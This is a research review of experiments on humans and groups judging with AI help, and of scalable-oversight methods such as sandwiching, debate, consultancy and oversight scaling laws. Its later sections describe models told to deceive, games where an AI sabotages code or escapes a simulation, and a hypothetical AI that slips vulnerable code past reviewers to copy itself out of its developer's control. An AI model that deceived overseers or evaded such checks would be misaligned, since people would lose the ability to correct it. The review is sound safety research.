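
Some experiments use **an AI that is wrong on chosen items**, because a strong AI might make only five mistakes in 100 questions, too few to show whether people can catch them. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes such a test. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, people were 53 to 67 percent better at telling emergencies from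 other cases than without it. When its predictions were most misleading, they were 96 to 120 percent worse. A fall of 100 percent means their ratings no longer separated the two groups, so at worst they were more worried about patients who were not emergencies. This study also tested individuals rather than groups, and the article was written by the researchers who ran it, who are promoting their testing method.

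Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, measured reliance with two rates. *Over-reliance* is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that people end up agreeing with. *Under-reliance* is the share of its right recommendations that they end up rejecting. If the AI is right a fraction *a* of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are *o* and *u*, people's accuracy is

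*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

People can agree with the AI without having been influenced by it. In the invented experiment, groups with AI answer 80 percent of the questions correctly when the AI is right, but groups without AI answer 50 percent of those same questions correctly. To measure influence, researchers can compare groups with and without AI on the same questions. They can also collect people's private answers before showing them the AI's advice, then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one and how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong.

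Chiang and colleagues used these rates to compare groups with individuals. They asked 93 individuals and 92 groups to predict whether six criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several American states have used. Groups agreed with it more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but the groups were not significantly more or less accurate. In some groups, members used the COMPAS prediction to settle disagreements.

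The similar accuracy is unsurprising, because COMPAS was right on only 57 percent of the cases in the pool. Suppose a group follows the AI 10 percentage points more often than an individual would, whether or not the AI is right. The right advice raises the group's accuracy by 5.7 points and the wrong advice lowers it by 4.3, a net gain of 1.4. If the AI were right 90 percent of the time, the same increase in deference would add 8 points. Whether groups' greater deference to AI is a problem therefore depends on how often the AI is right.

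The experiment doesn't show whether COMPAS helped anyone, because nobody made the final predictions without it. Assignment to conditions was also not fully random. If people waited more than five minutes for the rest of their group, the software moved them to the individual condition, so people who signed up at quiet times were more likely to work alone.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues then tested a way to make groups more careful. They built an AI adviser from data that left out Black defendants with relatively few earlier offences, so that it would do badly on such cases. In the experiment, it was right on 37.5 percent of those cases and 62.5 percent of the others. In some of the 120 groups, a second AI, based on GPT-3.5, argued against either the adviser or the majority of the group. It either posted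 its objections once at the start or kept responding throughout the discussion.

Of the four versions, only the one that argued against the adviser throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups that had just the adviser. The gain was small (0.135 on a standardized scale, p = 0.047) and would not be significant after a correction for testing four versions. These groups were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so researchers who relied on satisfaction would have rejected the most promising version.

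### How many groups does an experiment need?

Even a well-designed experiment can miss a useful gain if it has too few groups. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent *power*, which means that if the effect is real, four out of five such experiments would find a statistically significant difference. If the share of groups that choose correctly is *p*₁ without AI and *p*₂ with it, and *p̄* is the average of the two, the number of groups needed in each condition is

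*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

An experiment needs about 356 groups per condition to detect a rise from 30 to 40 percent. With two conditions and three people per group, that means 2,136 participants.

None of the published hidden-profile experiments with AI described above had nearly enough groups to detect a modest gain reliably. The city experiment had 70 groups per condition, and 31 percent of unaided groups chose correctly. With those numbers, researchers can reliably detect only a rise to about 54 percent or more. If AI raised the success rate to 41 percent, an experiment of that size would find a significant difference less than one time in four. Any significant gain it found would also exaggerate the effect, because only a measured gain of about 16 points or more would count as significant. Alsobay and colleagues chose their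 sample size to detect a difference in how many facts groups shared, not in what they decided.

Private answers collected from three group members after a discussion are not three independent results. If the answers within a group have a correlation of *c* and each group has *m* members, dividing the number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)*c* gives the effective sample size. With a correlation of 0.3, the 210 people in 70 groups of three provide about as much information as 131 independent people. A researcher who treats all 210 as independent will too often mistake chance for an effect of the AI.

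### Learning more from each group

Researchers can use fewer groups by giving decisions graded scores instead of marking them right or wrong. Suppose the quality of groups' decisions follows a bell curve, and 30 percent of groups decide well enough to count as correct. An AI that raises this to 40 percent improves average quality by 0.27 of a standard deviation. If researchers could measure quality directly, they would need about 214 groups per condition instead of 356.

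Researchers can get a graded score by having people divide 100 points among the options. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) uses this method with hidden-profile puzzles in which a leader questions three followers and then gives the answer. In the paper's example, the clues rule out three of the five options and leave the other two equally likely.

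| | A | B | C | D | E | Total distance from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Typical good leader | 50 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 34 |
| Typical bad leader | 28 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 108 |
| Guess | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 120 |

If only perfect answers counted, both leaders would be marked wrong, even though one had learned a great deal from the team and the other almost nothing.

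**Repeated tasks** help even more. If each group solves *k* problems and its results on different problems have a correlation of *r*, the study needs only *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k* times as many groups. With six problems and a correlation of 0.2, that is a third, so 119 groups per condition could detect the rise from 30 to 40 percent. However, groups may learn to distrust their first impression after it proves wrong on several puzzles in a row, so some puzzles should have an obvious answer that is right.

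Researchers can also have each group solve some problems with AI and others without it, which cancels out lasting differences between groups. But what people learn with AI may carry over to the problems they solve without it, as it did for the trainees reading lung scans. So half the groups should start without AI, and researchers should check whether the order made a difference.

With **AI-played partners**, researchers don't need to get several people online at the same time. Weidmann and colleagues had each of 249 leaders solve puzzles with six groups of human followers and six groups of AI followers. The leaders' scores in the two settings correlated at 0.67, or an estimated 0.81 after correcting for measurement error. The corrected figure was 0.69 after the researchers also accounted for skills such as reasoning and typing speed. A cheap test with AI followers can therefore identify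 many of the people who would lead a human team well.

The match was incomplete. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with human followers but not with AI ones, and the AI followers did not reproduce the variety of real people. The approach worked less well in the medical experiment, where Bean and colleagues repeated their test with AI-played patients. These patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real users did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. The approach probably worked better for Weidmann and colleagues because a real person still did the work they wanted to measure, while the simulated patients replaced that person. AI partners are therefore a reasonable way to compare many versions of an AI assistant on real people, but researchers should test the best versions again with all-human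 groups.

### Choices to make before the results are in

**The rule for counting a group as right** can change the size of an effect. Alsobay and colleagues asked each member what the group had decided, so someone who privately disagreed would still report the majority's choice. Córdova and colleagues asked for each member's own final choice, but paid a bonus only if everyone chose the best candidate, which gave members a reason to agree with the others. Researchers would do better to pay members for the accuracy of both their own private answers and the group's, name one rule as the main one, and publish the votes so that readers can apply other rules.

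**Dropped groups** can bias a randomized experiment if one condition loses more groups than another, or different kinds of groups. Alsobay and colleagues excluded 15 groups with a human facilitator and seven in each of the other conditions. The difference could be due to chance, and needing a sixth person to stay to the end may explain part of it. Calculating the best and worst cases shows how much dropped groups could change a result. Of the 70 remaining groups in each condition, 16 with AI and 22 without help chose correctly. If all seven dropped groups with AI had been right and all seven unaided ones wrong, AI would have improved accuracy by 1 percentage point. In the opposite case, it would have reduced accuracy by 17 points. Including the dropped groups therefore couldn't have shown a large benefit from AI in that sample.

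**Secret use of outside AI** makes the groups in different conditions more alike. Suppose a quarter of the supposedly unaided groups consult a chatbot that raises their success rate from 30 to 40 percent. The average for all the supposedly unaided groups becomes 32.5 percent, and the experiment needs about 640 groups per condition instead of 356 to detect the smaller difference. Alsobay and colleagues stopped participants from copying the task text, which also made it harder to paste into a chatbot, but people can still retype it or photograph the screen. Researchers can run part of the study in a laboratory, and afterwards ask participants whether they used AI and promise that the answer won't affect their pay.

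**Preregistration**, which means publishing the plan before collecting data, limits the temptation to choose whichever comparison looks best. With the six baselines in the invented table, a researcher could report anything from a 15-point gain to a 10-point loss. The plan should name the main baseline, the scoring rule, the number of groups and the reasons for excluding any. Researchers should also report clearly where they departed from it. Bean and colleagues, for example, say they added the tests of models working alone after registering their plan, and that technical failures made them change their rule for when to stop collecting data.

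### Recommended designs

For hidden-profile tasks, each group of three should solve six new puzzles, with a stated rule for choosing the best option. In some puzzles, all members should start out favouring the same wrong option, and in others the obvious option should be right. Researchers would randomly assign groups to a written reminder, an AI facilitator, or the same facilitator instructed to challenge the group's favourite option. With 120 groups in each condition, the experiment would need 1,080 people. Members would divide 100 points among the options before and after each discussion, and a majority vote would decide the group's answer. A few people should get all the facts from the start, to show how hard the puzzles are. An AI should also choose an option using the transcripts of the reminder-only groups, to show whether those groups had shared enough facts to find the answer.

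For **survival rankings**, the exercise should be new, with an answer key based on several experts' independent rankings. Some groups would work unaided, some would have an AI team member, and some would receive the AI's ranking on paper. Comparing the last two conditions would show whether talking to the AI adds anything. Other people would each work alone with the AI. In every condition with AI, researchers would randomly choose three items for it to rank badly and explain this to participants afterwards. Comparing people's rankings of the same items when the AI ranked them well and when it ranked them badly would show how readily people accept its mistakes. With 63 groups per condition, the experiment could detect a difference of half a standard deviation in the total error. The members' private rankings would provide the nominal group, and the AI would rank the items repeatedly on its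 own to provide its solo score.

For **forecasts**, the number of questions matters as much as the number of groups. Researchers should collect several hundred questions that will resolve within a few months, preferably on subjects where participants know things that the AI may not. Each group would forecast a random selection, and every question would go to groups with and without AI. Members would forecast privately, see the AI's forecast if their group has one, discuss the question and forecast again. The baselines would be the AI's forecast, made on the same day, and the median of the members' first forecasts. Researchers can't arrange for the AI to be wrong on chosen questions, because the answers don't exist yet, but they can randomly raise or lower the forecast that a group sees and tell participants about it at the end. If raising it by 20 percentage points raises the groups' forecasts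 by 8, the groups are giving the AI's forecast a weight of 0.4. Researchers can measure this weight before the questions resolve.

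## Do people judge better when AI that knows more than they do helps them?

Only some kinds of help have worked. In two experiments, people judged factual claims more accurately after following a debate between two AIs, but not after hearing from one AI that argued for an assigned answer. In two other experiments, people who checked the answers of a usually reliable AI were no more accurate than the AI itself. Most participants worked alone, so there is much less evidence about groups.

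### Sandwiching

Nobody can yet score how well people supervise an AI that knows more than every expert, because nobody has the answer key. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested practising on an easier case, an AI that knows more than some people but less than others. The name *sandwiching* comes from the AI's position between the two. The method has four steps:

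1. Researchers choose a task on which the AI outperforms ordinary people but not experts.
2. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the AI, using whatever method the researchers want to test. They can't ask the experts or read anything the experts have written.
3. When they are satisfied with the results, the experts grade them.
4. The researchers improve the method and try again.

The aim is a method that works the first time, so that people could eventually rely on it without an expert to check them. Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that had learned a lot about illness but tended to write like a random internet user. People with no medical training would have to get good advice from it without consulting a doctor or a textbook.

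In sandwiching, as in the group experiments, participants don't see the answer key, and researchers can compare their scores with and without help. A facilitator that starts with no facts can help only by improving the discussion, whereas the AI in sandwiching knows more than the people using it. Because it may be wrong or misleading, they also have to judge whether to trust its help.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They simplified Cotra's plan by letting people chat with the AI but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys in place of experts. One task used exam questions, many on specialized subjects. The other used questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that people couldn't read the whole story and needed the AI to find things in it.

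People using the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. Most experiments on people working with AI have not found such synergy. But the result comes from four people per task, each answering 100 questions. A fifth person on each task did far better than the others without help (84 percent against 57 on the exam questions, and 89 against 49 on the stories) and also beat the AI. Bowman and colleagues left these two out because sandwiching requires people who know less than the AI. That is reasonable, but they decided to do so after seeing the scores.

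People can also score higher than an AI without catching any of its mistakes. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions and the AI gets 70 percent of any set right. If the person answers those 30 and copies the AI on the rest, they get 30 + 49 = 79 right, nine more than the AI. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the same strategy gets only 1.5 more right than the AI on average. The advantage shrinks as the AI improves, which is when people will most need to supervise it.

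*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 2022 data and found signs of this strategy. On the exam questions, people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. This is only suggestive, since people may have talked longer about harder questions. It also doesn't explain the gain on the stories, where the person and the AI may have contributed different reading skills.

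### Two AIs or one?

Researchers have mostly compared two ways for a knowledgeable AI to inform a judge. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers. In *consultancy*, one AI argues for one answer, which researchers usually assign at random so that it is right half the time. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. If so, a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone could still tell which side had the better case.

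*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on people with strong opinions. From 650 candidates, the researchers chose 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. These people judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. The answer key came from experts who had checked the claims against scientific papers. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, with access to relevant sources. Judges answered once before the discussion, followed three rounds of argument in which they could ask questions, and then answered again.

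| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised the scores of both kinds of judges by about seven points. The 15.2-point figure for mainstream judges in the paper's summary is the gap between their final scores under debate and under consultancy, and about half of that gap comes from consultancy making them worse. The 448 sessions of each kind came from only 68 people, so the results are not independent.

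The overall change under consultancy is small because it combines two large, opposing effects, one from consultants who argued for the truth and one from consultants who argued for a falsehood. Rahman and colleagues published enough detail to separate the two.

| Judges | Consultant | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Right | 63% | 86% |
| Mainstream | Wrong | 64% | 29% |
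| Skeptical | Right | 61% | 82% |
| Skeptical | Wrong | 58% | 47% |

Both groups gained more than 20 points when the consultant was right. When it was wrong, mainstream judges lost 35 points and skeptics lost only 11, which is why mainstream judges got worse overall and skeptics improved. Perhaps people who distrust official advice are also slower to trust an AI, but the experiment didn't test this.

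Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Their final answers had a Brier score of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering "50 percent" every time. After debate, the score was 0.231.

Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with AI. GPT-4o scored 69.8 percent after debate, about the same as people. When it was given the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of a real participant, it scored 78.5 percent if the debaters were also told about these traits and 77.3 percent if they were not. The researchers suggest that such judges could help to supervise advanced AI. But the debaters were also GPT-4o, so the judge lacked only the information in their sources. Its training data may also have covered the claims. The result therefore provides little evidence about judges who know less than the AI they supervise.

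### Can debate correct a mistaken belief?

Most people have already heard the arguments about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 paper, tested debate on less familiar subjects with 507 people. The researchers chose ten scientific and technical developments, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair.

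The researchers measured people's beliefs in two stages before showing them any arguments. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers kept the numbers of people with correct and mistaken general beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the same example, the choices were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into such flights but concluded they weren't viable. About two-thirds of people gave specific answers that fitted their general belief.

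Each person then read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words per side, and answered the specific question again. Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, the share who were right rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. The share rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent among those who started with a mistaken general belief, and from 61.7 to 70.2 percent among the others.

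Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 19 (35 percent) changed their answer after the debate, compared with 4 of the 38 (11 percent) who started out right. This suggests that the arguments moved people toward the truth. If the debate had only confused people into switching at random, the score would still have moved toward 50 percent, because more people started out wrong than right, but both groups would have switched at about the same rate. The arguments didn't move people very far, though. With 92 people, a final score of 57.6 percent is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

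The true gain is probably smaller than 16 points. Two other sets of people read the same kind of debate before a discussion. Their scores rose after the debate from 52.0 to 63.0 percent in one set (127 people) and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent in the other (105 people). Across all 324 people, the score rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent, a gain of about 10 points with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 16. Some of this gain could come from taking a second look, because no comparison group simply thought again or read neutral material.

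Consultancy, in which people questioned a single AI, did not help. The 80 participants' score went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68.

The researchers also tested whether a lesson from one debate would transfer to a related question. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different one on the same topic. For example, someone might learn from a debate about American policy that supersonic airliners existed, and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a passenger flight or a test flight. Before the debate, 50.6 percent were right about the first statement, and afterwards 58.4 percent were right about the second, which was not significantly better than chance. The researchers cite the final score, which was almost the same as in the main debate condition, as evidence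 that the benefit transferred, but the difference between those two scores could plausibly be anything from −15 to +13 points. The test is also fairly easy, since learning that supersonic airliners existed is enough to rule out most of the false statements about them.

The paper's title contrasts people with weaker AI models, which had mixed results as judges. Debate improved GPT-5.2's score from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be chance. A small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. People improved more, partly because they had more to learn. The five leading models scored between 79 and 96 percent after debate, far above the people. The researchers think debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, which fits both the people's larger gains and the models' mixed results.

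Two gaps make the human result harder to interpret. No outside expert checked the 100 pairs of statements, so the answer key is the researchers' own reading of their sources. They also didn't report how Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored by itself. Other leading models got most of the answers right, so people would probably have done much better by asking an AI and believing it, though debate is meant for situations in which they can't safely trust its answers.

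### Checking an AI that is usually right

In ordinary use, an AI picks its own answer, and people usually know which answer it picked. Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could improve on such an AI if they knew only that it was correct most of the time. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and each had two possible answers.

In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's original answers were right on three of the four. People were right 55 percent of the time before the conversation and 71 percent after it. They would have scored 75 percent by copying the model's original answers.

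People could catch some of the model's mistakes. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases in which its original answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from its responses. But these successes didn't make up for the times people rejected a right answer, which happened in about 18 percent of the cases in which the model was originally right.

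Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the rest, but the difference could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, people who had read both sides were significantly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it is the most encouraging result in the study. Looking for contradictions may work poorly in future, because a more capable model could be wrong or deceptive without contradicting itself.

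The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. For a question about translating "cry" into Lojban, the list included looking up the exact meaning of each of the two candidate verbs.

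The list didn't help: people who had it scored 73 percent, compared with 74 percent for those who didn't. In the first wave of the study, people with the list did slightly but significantly worse. In the second, the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and relaxed the time limit, and the difference disappeared. A better list might have worked, since experts judged that only about 40 percent of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

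Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and checking those may make someone more convinced of its conclusion.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4's, at least one of the two, the person or GPT-4, would have been right on about 93 percent of the questions. Yet people who saw the AI's answer and also did their own research scored no higher than GPT-4 alone or people researching without it. The comparison is rough, because the ten people were not part of the randomized experiment and their scores ranged from 50 to 90 percent. It still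 suggests that people were bad at choosing between what the AI told them and what they could find out for themselves.

### Why judges' accuracy can be the wrong score

As with other AI advice, judges' accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. In Rahman and colleagues' sessions, judges were right 84 percent of the time when the consultant was right and 37 percent when the consultant was wrong. If the consultants had been right on three-quarters of the claims instead of half, and judges had reacted the same way, 72 percent of judgments would have been right. That is slightly better than the 70 percent after debate, even though the judges would have been just as easy to fool.

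Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine an extreme case of this problem, a procedure called OpenTrust in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on school maths problems, it chose the right one more than 90 percent of the time. OpenTrust would therefore make judges very accurate, but it would provide no oversight, because nobody would notice if the AI started to lie.

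They propose scoring a procedure by how much better an AI does when it argues for the truth. Researchers run each question twice, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of *p*ₜ in the first run and the false answer a probability of *p*𝒻 in the second, the *agent score difference* is

log *p*ₜ − log *p*𝒻

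OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes the AI completely in both runs. A positive score means that the AI does better when it is honest. This matters because developers train models on human ratings, and if false answers win approval as easily as true ones, that training doesn't teach a model to give true answers.

The experiment on COVID-19 claims can be scored in roughly this way by treating the share of judges who sided with the AI as the probability.

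| | AI arguing for the truth | AI arguing for a falsehood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 84% | 63% | 0.29 |
| Debate | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |

A consultant that argued for a falsehood persuaded judges three-quarters as often as one that told the truth. In debate, the false side won less than half as often as the true side. So debate gave the AI a much stronger reason to be honest, even though judges could have been just as accurate with a consultant that mostly told the truth.

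When researchers assign the AI's side by a coin flip, judges' accuracy gives much the same information as the gap between the two persuasion rates, because the gap equals twice the accuracy minus one. The two measures diverge when the AI chooses its own side, as it did in the studies by Recchia and colleagues and does in ordinary use. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to consultancy with random sides for a different reason, arguing that if debate beats it, this shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

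They tried their measure on 100 school maths problems, with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, judging stronger models, some of which had calculators. On a version of the score that runs from −2 to 2, debate scored about 1.4. A judge who heard no arguments scored 1.24, which here means an AI rewarded for agreeing with the judge would usually have had to tell the truth. Hearing one argument made almost no difference (1.23), but letting the judge question a consultant reduced the score to between 0.28 and 0.37. The back-and-forth seems to have made the judge easier to mislead.

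No people took part, so this demonstrates the measure more than it tests human oversight. The method also relies on models that lie when instructed to, and a model that had learned to deceive might lie more skilfully. An average score can also hide rare disasters. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of an AI that slips one piece of vulnerable code past its reviewers and uses it to copy itself out of the company's control. They suggest researchers also look at a procedure's worst scores.

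### Did voting or discussion help?

Only the October 2026 paper tested several human judges together. Its best group result came from 216 people who had read debates on their own, whom the researchers later sorted into 72 nominal groups of three that had read the same debate. A majority vote in these groups was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised the post-debate figure to 65.3 percent.

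These group gains look larger than the gains for individuals partly because of how voting works. A majority vote tends to score below individuals when most of them are wrong and above them when most are right. Debate raised the share of these 216 people who were right by 13 percentage points and the share of groups that were right by 19. The groups' final score is about what one would expect without any special group effect, because if three people are each right 58.6 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 63 percent of the time.

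Discussing the debate with other people did not measurably improve accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people joined chat rooms in groups of two to four, where one of the researchers encouraged everyone to take part. They talked for three to ten minutes and then answered again individually. Six people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and seven switched from right to wrong. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71.

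That may be because these people had no private facts to contribute, unlike the members of a hidden-profile group. They also didn't have to decide together, so the experiment didn't test whether a group would settle on the better-supported answer.

In the mixed human and AI discussions, each person joined a chat with two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, without being told what they were. Accuracy among the 105 participants rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could easily be chance. Each model had instructions to argue for one of the two statements, so the chat was closer to a second debate than to a discussion with AI teammates that could change their answers.

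The researchers also ran discussions among only AI judges. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 got worse when they had to agree, falling from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Panels of seven drawn from five different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The judges in the mixed panels also had varied invented backgrounds, so the mix of models may not explain the gain. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that copies of one model gain nothing from talking to each other.

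### What a group version would need

Almost all the evidence that debate helps people comes from individuals. Bowman and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, and Recchia and colleagues all had people work alone. Only the 127 people in the chat rooms discussed an AI debate with other human judges, and there was no randomly assigned comparison group that skipped the discussion.

A proper test would randomly assign whole groups to follow a debate, question a consultant, or read neutral material of the same length. Members would answer privately before the AI's arguments, after them, and again after discussing the question as a group. The group would then make one decision. Comparing that decision with a nominal group, formed by combining members' second private answers, would show whether the discussion added anything.

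Members would also need different information to discuss. If everyone reads the same debate, one persuasive falsehood can mislead them all. Researchers could instead give each member a different debate on the same question, or let members question the debaters separately and report back to the group. Comparing these groups with groups that share a single debate would show whether having different information makes members' errors less alike.

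Researchers should report how often groups accept true arguments separately from how often they accept false ones, because discussing a consultant's argument could either expose its flaws or reassure members that it sounds right.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than those run so far. Detecting a rise from 58 to 68 percent in the share of groups that decide correctly takes about 364 groups per condition if each group judges one question. If each group judges six questions and its results across questions correlate at 0.2, about 121 groups per condition would be enough. With three people per group and three conditions, that is about 1,090 people, roughly twice as many as in all five of the October 2026 study's human experiments combined.

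## How could these tests work where no expert knows the answer?

An expert's answer key is useful only while the expert knows more than the AI. After that, a group that follows the AI to the right answer may lose points because the key is wrong. This may already be happening in fact-checking. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts judged whether claims were true and agreed with one another only moderately (0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. The AI was right or the claim was ambiguous in 60 percent of cases. For example, one report said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained.

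A way of judging AI that works while experts can check it may also stop working once they can't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, explains why this is hard to rule out. If nobody can grade the real task, nobody can directly measure whether success on practice tasks carries over to it.

Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the expert, but have tried most of them only on AI models.

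| Approach | What replaces the expert | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the gap between judge and AI | A trend from easier cases | AI judges only |
| Use a key that needs no expert | Later events, proof checkers, software tests | Forecasts with people, software tests with AI judges |
| Split the question among specialists | Each specialist's knowledge of one field | Simulated specialists |
| Check for contradictions | The rules of probability | AI forecasters |

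### Widening the gap and extrapolating

Researchers can test judges against AI systems of increasing ability, measure how quickly the judges' accuracy falls, and extend the trend to systems that nobody can grade. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tried this with AI models as the judges. In each of four games, one model was the overseer and another tried to defeat it. The overseer had to identify a secret killer in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, find sabotage in a computer program, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis.

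The researchers used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 games in 11. Each model got one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The researchers plotted both ratings against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and fitted lines to the results. The lines could include flat stretches, because a model may be too weak to play or too good to improve.

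They then predicted what would happen with an AI rated 400 points above the first overseer. The predictions allow for a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so if each of four steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 66 percent of the time.

| Game | Predicted success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
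|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Sabotaged code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge could be right 50 percent of the time by flipping a coin, while an overseer acting at random in the other games would almost never win. Success falls further as the gap grows.

These numbers demonstrate the method better than they forecast real oversight. The models played deceptive roles because they were instructed to, and an AI narrator decided whether the escape had succeeded. In the code game, stronger models won more often because more of their sabotaged programs worked, not because they hid the sabotage better, so the curve for that game provides little evidence about deception.

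Extrapolation would be risky even with perfect games. Suppose researchers measure people's accuracy at three gaps and fit two curves to the results. On the first, a straight line, accuracy falls by 5 percentage points for every 100 points of gap. On the second, people lose a fifth of their remaining advantage over guessing for every 100 points of gap.

| Gap in Elo points | Straight line | Flattening curve |
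|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 100 | 70% | 70% |
| 200 | 65% | 66% |
| 400 | 55% | 60% |
| 600 | 45% | 57% |

At a gap of 600, one curve predicts that the AI will usually mislead people, while the other predicts that people will still do better than chance. Within the range researchers can measure, the curves differ by at most one percentage point, and they would need about 18,000 independent judgments to tell 65 percent from 66.

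### Is the gap a single number?

The approach also assumes that one measure of the gap predicts how well judges will do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In the study, a strong model solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A critic then said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution.

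The score in the last column is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing wrong ones.

| Strong model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 |
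| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |

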